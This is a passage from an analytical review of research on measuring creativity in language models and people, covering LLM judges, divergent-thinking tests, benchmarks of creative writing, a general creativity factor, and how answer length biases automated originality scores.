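Beaty and colleagues made AGC-Judge, which anyone can download, by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-30B on 48,299 of the corrected ratings. The fine-tuning took 20 minutes and cost $211. Both the ratings and the rated answers came from language models, whereas OCSAI and CLAUS were trained on people's ratings of people's answers.

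AGC-Judge closely matches the panel whose scores it was trained to reproduce. Its scores have a rank correlation of .94 with the panel's on held-out answers and models, and .83 on three tests that Beaty and colleagues kept out of training entirely.

How much that says about agreement with people depends on how well the panel agrees with people. If a scorer correlates at a with the panel, and the panel correlates at b with people, then the scorer's correlation with people must lie between

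ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Suppose the panel's correlation with human ratings, b, is .66. If a scorer correlates with the panel at .97, its correlation with human ratings must be between .46 and .82. If it correlates with the panel at .83, the range is .13 to .97, which rules out almost nothing. A scorer that closely matches the panel predicts human ratings about as well as the panel does, and only human ratings can show how well that is. The three judges also agree more on some tasks than on others, with correlations ranging from .30 on "shower thoughts" (short, funny observations) to .88 on a test of creative writing.

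Beaty and colleagues checked AGC-Judge against people, using 718 very short stories by humans, GPT-3 and GPT-4 from an earlier study. Its scores correlated at .65 with the human ratings and at .80 with those of a GPT judge from the same study. The GPT judge had correlated at .66 with the human ratings, so AGC-Judge matched them about as well as a much more expensive model did. The gap between .65 and .80 came from the machine-written stories. On stories by people, AGC-Judge correlated at about .74 with both the human raters and the GPT judge. On GPT-4's stories, it correlated at .86 with the GPT judge and .65 with the human raters. It also rated GPT-4's stories half a point higher than stories by people, a difference that didn't appear in the human ratings.

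That check was also more favourable to AGC-Judge than it looks. The prompt identified each story as written by a person or a model, and included a warning that LLM judges tend to favour machine writing and an instruction to concentrate on the idea. Researchers who compare people with machines usually take care to hide from human judges who or what wrote each piece.

### What LLM judges count as creative

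If models and people agree only moderately, they may be rewarding different things. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) reports three studies of this. The studies used one model from each of six companies, including small, cheap models such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The first study used a list of 26 standards that, according to earlier research, people use to judge whether a product is creative. Some concern the idea itself, such as whether it is rare or combines opposites, and others concern its context, such as whether it comes from a famous brand. Each model rated the importance of every standard 100 times on a scale from 1 to 7. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the models as a group apply 17 of the 26. Almost all the novelty standards ranked near the top, and "name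 brand" ranked last. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast each applied 20, and Gemini only 11.

The count of 17 is doubtful. Lyu and colleagues say that a standard counts only if the whole confidence interval around its average rating lies above 4, the middle of the scale. By their reported figures, 11 standards pass, and the other six have averages above 4 but intervals that include it. The result of the comparison was also almost inevitable, because the list contains only standards that people use, so a model could apply fewer of them than people do but not more.

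The third study tested behaviour and is the most convincing of the three. Each of 1,195 people read about one of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Some read only a description, while others also read a sentence about the product's context, such as its brand, its popularity or how fashionable it was. The extra sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01. It affected people most when it concerned fashion (0.33) or brand (0.29). When it concerned social approval or credibility, its effects on people and models didn't differ significantly.

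Lyu and colleagues describe the models as less sensitive to context. That may be a weakness for a company choosing a product to sell, but it looks more like a strength in a test of originality, since using a fork as a bridge for ants is no more original when a famous brand makes the fork. By the standard definition of creativity, people's greater sensitivity to context was the mistake, and a scoring model trained on their ratings would learn to repeat it.

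In the second study, three trained people and the six models rated 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' average rating correlated at .50 with the people's. The best single model, GPT-4.1 mini, reached .52, and the two weakest reached .41. By the formula used earlier for judges, one of the three people would correlate at about .53 with the average of the other two. GPT-4.1 mini therefore did roughly as well as one more human rater, in line with the German results.

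Lyu and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the models ignoring context. That is doubtful, because the ideas in their study came without context such as brands or sales figures. They also note that the models with the most standards agreed best with people, but they tested only six models, and those with the most standards may have been more capable overall. Beaty and colleagues had 74 models rate 1,862 answers that people had already rated. Models with higher scores on AGC-Bench agreed more closely with the human ratings (r = .66).

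## Whether test scores predict creative work

Even a scorer that agreed perfectly with human raters would only show how original an answer about a fork is. People care about the score because they hope it also predicts creative work. In people, the measured link is much weaker than Domanti and colleagues suggest when they call divergent thinking a "reliable indicator of real world achievements".

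### What the evidence from people allows

The evidence for the DAT in people has two steps. The DAT correlates with the AUT, usually at .32 to .51, and the AUT correlates with creative achievement, which people usually report themselves on a questionnaire. Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones) of the second link. One from 2008 found a correlation of .22. An updated analysis, *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement* (Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found .17.

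These two correlations don't show how well the DAT itself predicts achievement. If the DAT were related to achievement only through what it shares with the AUT, its correlation with achievement would be the product of the two, between .05 (.32 × .17) and .11 (.51 × .22). It could be higher if the DAT also measures something relevant to achievement that the AUT misses. Finding out requires giving people the DAT and looking at their creative work.

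Suppose a test correlates with achievement at .20, in the middle of the range for the AUT. The test then accounts for .20², or 4%, of the differences between people in achievement. If test scores and achievement both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the test has a 56% chance of being in the top half for achievement, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. A school that selects the top tenth of its pupils on the test would select 17 of every 100 pupils who will later be in the top tenth for achievement, compared with 10 if it chose by lottery.

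A correlation of .20 is a poor basis for decisions about one child. It is more useful for research on large groups, because a study of about 200 people has a good chance of detecting it. It is unreasonable to expect a much higher correlation from a few minutes of listing uses for a fork, since creative achievement depends on training, money, persistence and luck as well as ideas. Intelligence tests do no better, correlating with it at about .16.

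Jay Olson, the DAT's main developer, said that it "measures only a sliver of one type of creativity", according to Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021).

None of this evidence covers language models. According to *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), some researchers think it is misguided to give models psychological tests designed for people, because models and people differ so fundamentally. Researchers can test this objection by checking whether models with higher test scores also do better creative work.

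### Fifty-five models, four tests and seven benchmarks

Schapiro and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind, giving four tests to 55 models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Three were the DAT, the Conditional DAT (which adds a cue word) and a 30-item version of the RAT. The fourth, PACE, asks for chains of 20 words in which each word is associated only with the one before it. A chain from "rock" might run through "stone", "pebble" and "beach" to "hourglass" and "alarm". A computer measures how far each word is in meaning, on average, from all the earlier ones, and chains with larger distances score higher.

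The researchers then looked up the same models' scores on seven published benchmarks of creative work, none of which covered all 55 models. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

| Benchmark | What the model does | What produces the score | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Creative Writing | Answers users' own writing requests | Users' votes between two answers | .87 |
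| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Answers 32 difficult writing prompts | An LLM judge | .77 |
| Mazur Creative Writing | Writes a short story that includes required elements | Several LLM judges | .47 |
| Hivemind | Answers the same open question repeatedly | Distance between the answers' embeddings | −.59 |
| NoveltyBench | Answers the same open question repeatedly | A formula that gives no extra credit for repeats | −.32 |
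| Kombine | Finds links between unrelated things and invents new concepts from them | Embeddings and LLM judges | .61 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Proposes a research idea from one keyword | LLM judges | .18 |

The first three benchmarks cover creative writing, and the next two cover output variety, which is how much a model's answers to the same question differ. Kombine covers combining ideas, and LiveIdeaBench covers scientific ideas.

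The last column shows why a simple correlation isn't enough. Models that do well on an academic exam also tend to win votes for their creative writing, so a creativity test could predict the votes just by picking out the generally stronger models. A researcher could do that more directly with MMLU-Pro.

Schapiro and colleagues therefore used two criteria. **Validity** is the correlation between test scores and benchmark scores. **Specificity** is the correlation that remains after removing general capability from the benchmark scores. To calculate it, they predict each model's benchmark score from its MMLU-Pro score, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and correlate the remainders with the test scores. For example, a model that is predicted to get 1,350 points on a writing benchmark but gets 1,400 has a remainder of +50, meaning that it writes better than its general capability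 would suggest.

### A ceiling on specificity

A test can't always do well on both criteria. Let v be the test's validity, R the benchmark's correlation with general capability, and a the test's own correlation with general capability. Then

specificity = (v − a × R) / √(1 − R²).

Once v and R are known, a can't take just any value. If a test and general capability both track the benchmark closely, for example, they must also track each other. In general, a has to lie within √((1 − v²)(1 − R²)) of v × R. Putting the most favourable a into the formula gives the highest specificity that a test can reach:

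specificity ≤ v × √(1 − R²) + |R| × √(1 − v²).

For Arena Creative Writing, where R is .87, a test that predicted the votes perfectly would have v = 1. The second term would then be zero, and the ceiling on the test's specificity would be √(1 − .87²), or about .49. The ceiling is this low because most of what the test would predict is general capability. On NoveltyBench, where R is −.32, a perfect test could reach .95.

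### What the tests predicted

In each cell of the table below, the first number is the validity and the second is the specificity. An asterisk means that chance alone would produce a correlation that large less than one time in twenty.

| Benchmark | DAT | PACE | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Creative Writing | .49\*, .39\* | .71\*, .41\* | .62\*, .15 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | .76\*, .53\* | .71\*, .30 | .44\*, .08 |
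| Mazur Creative Writing | .61\*, .68\* | .76\*, .52\* | .51\*, .28 |
| Hivemind | .30, −.01 | −.05, .07 | −.24, −.12 |
| NoveltyBench | .06, .08 | .10, .17 | −.02, −.01 |
| Kombine | .69\*, .32 | .70\*, .22 | .58\*, .14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | .23, .20 | .44\*, .28 | .23, .07 |

The DAT was the best predictor of creative writing, and the only test with significant validity and specificity on all three writing benchmarks. This is surprising because a simple greedy algorithm can beat the test.

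PACE had higher validity than the DAT on two of the three writing benchmarks, but more of its validity came from general capability. PACE was also the only test with significant validity for scientific ideas, though its specificity for them was not significant.

The RAT seems to measure general capability in models and little else. It predicted all three writing benchmarks and Kombine, but none of its specificities was significant. The formula's ceiling can't be the reason, because it allows a specificity of up to .99 at the RAT's validity of .62 on Arena. The RAT's actual specificity of .15 implies a correlation of about .63 with MMLU-Pro, compared with about .34 for the DAT. Both correlations are rough, because models without an MMLU-Pro score are left out when specificity is calculated.

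The Conditional DAT, which Nakajima and colleagues designed as an improvement on the DAT, had no significant correlation with any benchmark. Its validity on the three writing benchmarks was .00, .04 and .29, so in these data naming more varied words around the cue did not go with better creative work. Its appropriateness score, which measures how closely a model sticks to the cue word, did better on its own, with .50 on Arena and .58 on Kombine.

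### High scores with the same words every time

No test significantly predicted output variety, not even the DAT, in which a model lists words that are as different from each other as possible. The DAT measures variety within a single list, so a model can score well and still produce nearly the same list again. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score of the 55 models, but "quasar" appeared in 39 of its 40 lists at the lowest of the three temperatures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fifth, and "justice" appeared in all 40 of its lists at every temperature. Command R+ ranked 14th but rarely repeated a word.

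Part of the cause may be instruction tuning, the training that teaches a language model to follow requests. Schapiro and colleagues compared five base models, which had only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the average DAT score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of distinct words across 40 lists from 296 to 97. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model went from 341 distinct words to 13, and its score still rose by two points.

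The researchers call this pattern "jagged creativity", meaning that a model's ability to give one original answer may not match its ability to give many different answers. The examples support this well. The correlations are weaker evidence, because only 25 to 27 models had scores on the variety benchmarks. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant, so the DAT's .30 on Hivemind could reflect a real but modest link. The specificity of −.01 comes from only 21 models, and losing the other four may account for some of the drop.

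### How far to trust the writing result

The DAT's correlation of .61 with Mazur Creative Writing is also imprecise. It comes from 21 models, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about .24 to .82. Many of the models are closely related, such as successive versions of Claude, so they provide less information than 21 unrelated models would. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and say they could have missed a small link between the tests and scientific ideas.

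The result also depends somewhat on the embeddings. The figures in the table are averages over three sets. With GloVe alone, as in the original DAT, the specificities on Arena and EQ-Bench fall to .29 and .31 and are not significant, while the specificity on Mazur remains significant at .55. DAT scores computed in the usual way are therefore likely to have a weaker link with writing than the headline result.

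The way the benchmarks are scored is a more basic problem. LLM judges score EQ-Bench, Mazur and LiveIdeaBench, and part of Kombine. If these judges favor unusual vocabulary, models that use words like "quasar" might do well on both the DAT and the writing benchmarks without writing better. Only Arena uses human votes, and the DAT had its lowest validity for writing there, .49 compared with .76 on EQ-Bench. This is consistent with such a bias, although the two benchmarks also cover different models, and the DAT's specificity on Arena is still significant. Arena's voters are also ordinary users, who may reward a helpful answer as much as a creative one.

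The study gives decent evidence that models with higher DAT scores tend to get higher ratings for creative writing. The correlations are much higher than the .17 to .22 between the AUT and achievement in people, but the two aren't comparable. The benchmark averages ratings of many pieces written under identical conditions, while achievement in people is measured with a questionnaire meant to cover their whole lives. The models also range from tiny ones that can barely follow instructions to the strongest available in early 2026, and correlations tend to be higher in such a varied group.

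### Standard tests and professional judges

In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), who work at the company Springboards.ai, asked 16 AI models for advertising ideas for 100 brands, such as Nike, IKEA and UNICEF. They requested a surprising insight in under ten words, a campaign idea in under 50 words, and a "wild" idea that no traditional agency would dare to present. Then 678 people, mostly advertising and marketing professionals, made 11,012 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers, picking the better one each time.

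The researchers turned these choices into a strength θ for each model, using the rule that

P(model i beats model j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ is the same function as in Judge Response Theory.

DeepSeek Chat ranked first (θ = 0.18) and GPT-3.5 Turbo last (θ = −0.27). The difference of 0.45 means DeepSeek Chat would beat GPT-3.5 Turbo only 61% of the time.

Bhat and colleagues also gave the models four kinds of task adapted from standard creativity tests: finding new uses for objects, working out the consequences of impossible events, writing short fiction and solving practical problems. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on some or all of the four traditional scores. The table shows the rank correlations between the rankings from these scores and the professionals' ranking.

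| Task | Originality | Flexibility | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uses and improvements | .33 | – | – |
| Consequences of impossible events | .13 | −.08 | .00 |
| Short fiction | .20 | – | −.10 |
| Practical problems | .32 | – | – |

None of these is significant with 16 models. For new uses, almost every model got the top score for fluency and flexibility, so those scores couldn't distinguish between the models.

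Bhat and colleagues conclude that success on standard tests doesn't translate directly into value in advertising. That is plausible, but their result could have at least two other explanations. The professionals' preferences were so close that there was little to predict. Also, the scores came from GPT-4o, which may be a poor judge. When GPT-4o and two other LLM judges chose between the same pairs of advertising ideas as the professionals, their model rankings correlated with the professionals' at .04 to .63, depending on the judge, its instructions and the kind of idea. If LLM judges can't reliably reproduce the professionals' ranking from the ideas themselves, their scores on a different task are unlikely to predict it.

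The study doesn't contradict the DAT's link with creative writing, since none of the four tasks involves listing unrelated words. But the two studies' results differ on how much a general creativity score predicts. In advertising, such scores predicted almost nothing, while the next study found that models good at one kind of creative task were usually good at the rest.

### One factor behind 67 tests

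Baer and other psychologists have long argued over whether creativity is one general ability or many separate ones. Beaty and colleagues tested this question in AI models, using the 67 text-only tests in AGC-Bench and 83 models released between 2024 and 2026. They grouped the tests into six domains (brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour) and averaged each model's scores within each domain.

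The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in the six domain scores (4.89 of 6 units, one per domain), and no other factor accounted for more than 0.47 units. A model that does well in humour is therefore very likely to do well in science and problem solving too. Beaty and colleagues call the main factor C, by analogy with g, the general factor in human intelligence.

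The factor is robust to some changes in which tests are included. It accounted for 85.5% of the variation when the researchers used only tests scored by LLM judges and 73.6% when they used only tests scored by formulas. It also barely changed when they left out stories, the largest domain.

C may still be the same thing as general capability. The AGC-Bench score had a rank correlation of .62 with MMLU-Pro and .55 with a test of abstract reasoning, in which a model works out how a string of letters has changed and applies the same rule in a shuffled alphabet. Beaty and colleagues say these correlations mirror human research, but both are more than twice the average correlation in people. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found an average of .25.

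To show that C is separate from reasoning, Beaty and colleagues removed the letter-string scores from the six domain scores. A single factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variation. But letter strings are a narrow test. The AGC-Bench score correlates more strongly, at .77, with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and work as an agent. The researchers did not use this index as their main comparison because it mixes reasoning with knowledge. That makes sense for isolating reasoning, but a mixed index is better suited to checking whether C is general capability. The letter-string analysis does not show how much of C would be left after removing the index.

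AGC-Bench uses formulas to score 58 of its 78 tests, and many of these formulas check an answer against a reference answer, as in an ordinary exam.

### Telling models to be creative

Beaty and colleagues offer an experiment as evidence that their measure tracks creativity specifically. They gave 18 models the same tasks under two instructions, "be creative" and "be effective". In a second experiment, they compared ten models with their reasoning mode on and off. The average change in score, divided by the spread of the changes across models, was 1.40 for the creative instruction and 0.34 for the reasoning mode. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 92% of models would score higher with the creative instruction, and about 63% with reasoning turned on.

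This supports the claim up to a point, since a measure of general capability should respond more to reasoning than to an instruction to be creative. However, these experiments used embeddings to score how novel and varied the answers were, and a model told to be creative will naturally give more unusual answers. LLM judges found 99.4% of the answers valid, but no human rater checked whether they were also better. The instruction to "be effective" may also have lowered scores, which would make the creative instruction look stronger than it is.

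The experiments also provide little evidence about the 67-test score that produced C, because they used five other tasks. Across 80 models, the rank correlation between the two sets of tasks was only .56. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 14th on the 67 tests and last on the five tasks, and a small Mistral model ranked 69th on the tests and third on the tasks.

### The same tasks for people and models

People and models took the same five tasks from the Creativity Assessment Platform: the AUT, scientific thinking, design problems, completing metaphors and writing a short story. After LLM judges filtered out off-task entries, 201 people and 80 models remained. The researchers used embeddings to score novelty and variety, and corrected the scores for length. The best person scored 0.65 and the best model, Kimi K2, scored 0.53, but there were two and a half times as many people as models, which gave people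 more chances to produce the top score.

Beaty and colleagues measured how closely scores on the five tasks were related using Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when those that do well on one task also do well on the others. Alpha was .64 for models and .42 for people, a difference that chance would produce less than 3% of the time. For five tasks, alpha is 5r / (1 + 4r), where r is the average correlation between two tasks, so r is about .26 for models and .13 for people. Creative ability was therefore more general in models, but it wasn't very general in either group. The single factor looked much stronger on the 67 tests partly because each domain score there was an average over many tests, which cancels out a lot of noise.

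At these values of r, a person who scores one standard deviation above average on the AUT should score about .13 standard deviations above average on another of the five tasks, and a model with the same relative score should be about .26 above. A high AUT score is therefore better evidence of wider ability in a model than in a person.

### What this means for measurement invariance

In the invented example of the two school classes, the expected score was a starting point plus 0.4 times ability. More generally, let

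score = c + b × θ + noise,

where θ is general creative ability. Invariance requires b and c to be the same for people and models on every task.

The difference in alpha could mean that b differs between people and models, in which case invariance would fail. If θ has a variance of .15 in both groups and the noise has a variance of 1, then b = 1 gives the people's correlation of .13 and b = 1.5 gives the models' .26. But the correlations would be the same if b were 1 in both groups and the models varied more in ability, with a variance of .35. That is quite possible, because the 80 models include both small and very large ones. The result is therefore a reason to doubt invariance, but it doesn't show that invariance fails.

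Alpha gives no information about c, because adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the correlations unchanged. It therefore can't be used to detect a boost on every task, like the one the second class would have got from reading about every object on the test.

Psychologists' standard test for both problems is to fit the equation to the two groups separately, then require b to be the same in both, then c as well, and check at each step whether the fit gets noticeably worse. No published study appears to have done this for people and language models on a creativity test. The nearest evidence is indirect, such as Moon and colleagues' finding about CLAUS.

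Such a test would also be hard to run, because it usually needs a few hundred members in each group, and there are not that many models that differ from one another the way people do. Running one model hundreds of times wouldn't solve this, since the runs would differ only by chance, not in ability.

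## Whether scores of short ideas reward length and machine wording

Cronbach's alpha can't detect a bias that raises one group's scores on every task. For chatbots, the most likely source of such a bias is length. They write longer, more detailed answers than people, and a scorer may mistake the detail for originality. In the comparison by Hubert and colleagues, GPT-4's answers on the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) were more than four times as long as people's. If the scoring rewarded length even slightly, GPT-4 had an advantage on every object.

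Researchers who report that a model is more original than people may only have found that the model writes more, although the extra detail can have value.

### Length and scores before chatbots

In 1970 Paulus and colleagues derived formulas that predicted scores on the Torrance Tests from features such as the number of words and their average length. Forthmann and Doebler rediscovered these formulas and concluded, in *Fifty years later and still working*, that they still work. The formulas ignore what the words mean, so their success shows only that length and scores are correlated. People with better ideas may need more words to explain them, or scorers may like long answers.

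Length also depends on things unrelated to ideas, such as typing speed. Forthmann, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *Are longer verbal expressions really semantically more similar to each other?*, describe an earlier study in which 199 people had two and a half minutes per object to list uses for a rope, a garbage bag and a paperclip. That study treated typing speed as a confounding variable, since a fast typist can write more words in the same time.

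Human raters don't always reward length. The raters in one of Beaty and Johnson's groups liked long answers. But in *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (Maltese, Pelletier and Guichardaz, 2024), 199 people rated work by humans and AI on three tasks, including the AUT, and gave longer AUT answers lower marks for originality. Length may therefore not help chatbots with every panel.

Length can lower semantic distance too. Forthmann, Oyebade and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Latent Semantic Analysis to Divergent Thinking is Biased by Elaboration*, used a simulation to show that the number of words in an answer shifts its score. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen when the program adds the embeddings of the words. Suppose every embedding has length 1, a share s of its squared length lies in a direction common to all words, and the rest points in a random direction.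 As the program adds more words, the common parts pile up while the random parts partly cancel. The cosine between the object and an answer of n unrelated words is then about

cosine = s × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × s).

With s = .10, the distance is .90 for a one-word answer, .82 for four words and .75 for 16. The longest answer looks less remote, although none of its words is particularly related to the object. With s = 0, the distance is 1 at every length. This fits Forthmann and colleagues' report that the bias occurs when at least one column in the set of embeddings has a nonzero average.

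Researchers can reduce the bias by deleting "stop words" such as "and" and "for" before scoring. The 2019 study found that a correction based on simulations reduces the remaining bias. Forthmann and colleagues also tried adjusting the columns directly, which takes less computing. These fixes suit a formula whose workings are known, but nobody can calculate in advance how much a longer answer will gain from a scoring model or an LLM judge.

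### LLM judges and long answers

Studies of other kinds of writing suggest that LLM judges often favour longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges compared summaries of 200 articles. Without controls for length, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, and winners averaged 13 to 14 words longer than losers. But a longer summary may also be better because it covers more of the article.

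The experiment in *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests whether judges prefer longer answers for their length or for their completeness. In some pairs the longer answer was more complete, because the researchers had cut the other one short. In others the longer answer only added filler. All five judges usually chose the complete answer, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 marked down filler, while the other judges favoured the longer answer regardless of its content.

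An LLM judge isn't necessarily wrong to score a longer answer higher. On the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), that depends on whether the extra words add to the idea or only describe it in more detail.

### Four scorers, one set of answers

Domanti and colleagues addressed this question in April 2026 with 4,813 Italian answers about a shoe and a fork. A group of 81 psychology students gave 1,265 of the answers, and ChatGPT-4o gave the other 3,548 in 81 separate chats. Two trained raters had already scored every answer for originality from 1 to 5 without knowing its source.

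The researchers then scored the same answers with OCSAI and CLAUS. They also had GPT-4o rate them, using the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-4o scored each answer from 10 to 50 and CLAUS scored each from 0 to 1, and the researchers converted both to the raters' scale.

They also divided the students into a more creative and a less creative half by each student's average score, separately for each scorer. The more creative half may therefore include different students under OCSAI's scores than under the raters' scores.

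The raters gave ChatGPT's answers an average score of 1.99, compared with 2.11 for the more creative half of the students and 1.96 for the less creative half. ChatGPT scored highest with all three automatic scorers.

Finally, the researchers used a method from Arora and colleagues to cut each answer to its core idea, then ran the automatic scorers again. The students' answers needed less cutting. For example, "as small bag" became "small bag".

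The table shows average scores for the full answers, then for the core ideas. Scores are comparable only within a column because the scorers use the scale differently.

| Source of the answers | OCSAI | CLAUS | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2.87 → 2.77 | 3.31 → 3.02 | 3.49 → 2.06 |
| More creative students | 2.70 → 2.80 | 3.09 → 3.10 | 3.07 → 2.78 |
| Less creative students | 2.62 → 2.46 | 2.96 → 2.95 | 2.37 → 2.04 |

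When scoring the core ideas, all three scorers ranked the more creative students highest, though the difference was only marginally significant for OCSAI (p = .051). OCSAI and CLAUS still ranked ChatGPT above the less creative students, as the raters did for the full answers. GPT-4o's scores no longer distinguished between ChatGPT and the less creative students.

GPT-4o's scores changed the most when the answers were shortened. Its average fell by 1.43 points for ChatGPT's answers, which its own model wrote, and by about 0.3 for each half of the students. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o gave filler lower scores, so it may have scored ChatGPT's extra detail as part of the idea rather than as filler.

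The automatic scorers' original preference for ChatGPT seems less specific than **self-preference**, the term Domanti and colleagues use for it. The term suggests that a model recognises and favours its own kind of writing, but CLAUS also ranked ChatGPT first and is not a version of it. Shortening the answers removed most of the advantage that CLAUS had given them, as one would expect if CLAUS rewarded detail regardless of who wrote it.

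### The average student

The ranking in Domanti and colleagues' study depends partly on comparing ChatGPT with the higher-scoring half of the students. Because that half was chosen for its high scores, its mean would be above the mean of all students even if the students differed only by luck. If the students' averages follow a bell curve, the gap is about 0.8 standard deviations.

Domanti and colleagues reasonably argue for splitting the students, because a single human average hides the fact that some people outperform the machine. They didn't split the ChatGPT sessions because the sessions' averages were almost identical. Still, a comparison with all the students is needed to tell whether shortening removed ChatGPT's advantage over people in general.

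Averaging the two halves gives a rough comparison. Shortening answers to their core ideas cut ChatGPT's lead over the average student from 0.21 points to 0.14 on OCSAI, a drop of only about a third. On CLAUS, the lead fell from just under 0.3 to zero. On GPT-4o, ChatGPT led by 0.77 with full answers, but the students led by 0.35 with core ideas.

### What cutting an answer removes

An example from Arora and colleagues shows how shortening an answer to its core idea can remove content. One AI-generated use for a shoe is 29 words long. It starts with a three-word name, "Portable Zen Garden", followed by 17 words of instructions for filling the shoe with fine sand and adding pebbles and a rake made from toothpicks. The last nine words are a promise of instant relaxation "for the foot-weary soul on the go". The core idea keeps only the name.

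Removing the sales pitch makes the comparison fairer, because the pitch adds nothing to the idea and few students would include one when speaking under a time limit. But the instructions add to the idea by explaining how a shoe could hold a garden, and the toothpick rake is arguably the cleverest part. Someone who sees only "Portable Zen Garden" may find it baffling, or may credit it for having little to do with shoes without knowing whether it would work.

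The name may also keep some of the machine's style. It reads like a product title, while a student with the same idea might have said "put sand in it". If a scorer gives higher scores to polished names, cutting the answer to its name removes the length but not that advantage.

The same rule could reduce a short human answer, such as the student's ant bridge, to "bridge for ants", which keeps the original part, or to "bridge", which loses it. Whoever shortens the answer has to decide which details belong to the idea, and that decision can change the score.

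### What the raters' scores can settle

Domanti and colleagues' two raters scored only the full answers, so their scores don't show whether ChatGPT's ideas seemed less original without the detail. If the raters had also given the shortened ideas lower scores, the fall in automatic scores would have been at least partly justified. The same human scores for both versions would have been much better evidence that the automatic scorers had rewarded description. The researchers recommend testing how elaboration affects human raters.

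The raters' scores for the full answers are also a coarse benchmark, since nearly all of them were 2s and only 19 of the 4,813 answers scored 4 or more. The raters' agreement could still reach .93 because a few unusual answers can almost entirely determine that statistic.

Suppose two raters score 100 answers. Both give 94 of them a 2 and five of them a 4, and for the last answer one gives a 4 and the other a 3. Their agreement, calculated with the formula for the reliability of an average, is about .99. That figure reflects their agreement on the few standout answers, not whether the other 94 differ in originality. If an automatic scorer gives those 94 answers different scores, the human ratings can't be used to tell whether it is detecting real differences or responding to length.

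The raters' scores also differ little between groups. ChatGPT scored 0.03 points higher than the less creative students (p = .048) and 0.12 points lower than the more creative ones. This ranking is plausible, but it is based on a small share of the answers.

The raters may also have been biased. They saw ChatGPT's full answers mixed with transcripts of students speaking, and the difference in style may have revealed which answers came from ChatGPT. If they marked answers down for sounding like a chatbot, the automatic scorers overrated ChatGPT by less than the comparison suggests. OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4o agreed with one another fairly well, with correlations from .61 to .77 across all answers, while OCSAI agreed only weakly with the raters. Either a bias shared by the three automatic scorers or raters giving nearly every answer a 2 would produce this pattern.

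### Two more studies with OCSAI

Min Tang and colleagues found a similar conflict between human and OCSAI scores in a study of teamwork (Dolan, 2025, *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*). They assigned 202 university students in Germany to work with another student, Google or ChatGPT. The tasks included thinking of uses for pants and a fork, and imagining a world without food.

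Human judges rated the ideas of student pairs as the most original on all three tasks. They saw no meaningful difference between the ideas of students who used ChatGPT and those of students who used Google. OCSAI instead rated the ideas written with ChatGPT, which were also longer, above those of the student pairs.

Tang and colleagues then controlled for length in characters. Domanti and colleagues say this significantly reduced the ChatGPT group's advantage, while Dolan writes that the advantage disappeared. Either way, length explained a good part of the disagreement between OCSAI and the judges. The study is weaker evidence about ideas a chatbot produces alone, because students chose what to submit and may have edited it.

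Arora, Thabane and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence models outperform students on divergent and convergent thinking assessments*, got a different result. They compared 46 people with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0, and reduced the chatbots' AUT answers to their core ideas to make them resemble the people's. OCSAI still rated the chatbots' ideas as more original, on both the median idea and the best idea, and ChatGPT-4o scored highest.

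Arora and colleagues' findings agree with those of Domanti and colleagues more than the two studies' conclusions suggest. Arora and colleagues treated people as a single group when comparing them with chatbots. In Domanti and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's core ideas also scored higher than the average student's on OCSAI, and the more creative half of the students beat ChatGPT by only 0.04 points. The studies still differ on the best ideas, where Arora and colleagues found a clear lead for the chatbots.

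OCSAI scored the shortened chatbot ideas higher, possibly because they were better or because it rewards something else about machine wording, such as names like "Portable Zen Garden". Arora and colleagues question whether current methods are suitable for assessing the creativity of AI.

### Controlling for length with statistics

Tang and colleagues' method keeps every word of the answers and adjusts the scores afterwards. In its simplest form, the researcher estimates c, the number of points that an extra word adds when the type of author stays the same, and calculates

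adjusted gap = raw gap − c × difference in average length.

Suppose that chatbot answers average 16 words and a score of 3.2, and that people's answers average 4 words and a score of 2.6. The raw gap is 0.6 points and the difference in length is 12 words. If each extra word adds .05 points to the score (c = .05), the adjusted gap is zero. If c = .03, the chatbots still lead by 0.24. If longer answers score lower, as they did with Maltese and colleagues' raters, c might be −.02, and the adjustment would widen the gap to 0.84.

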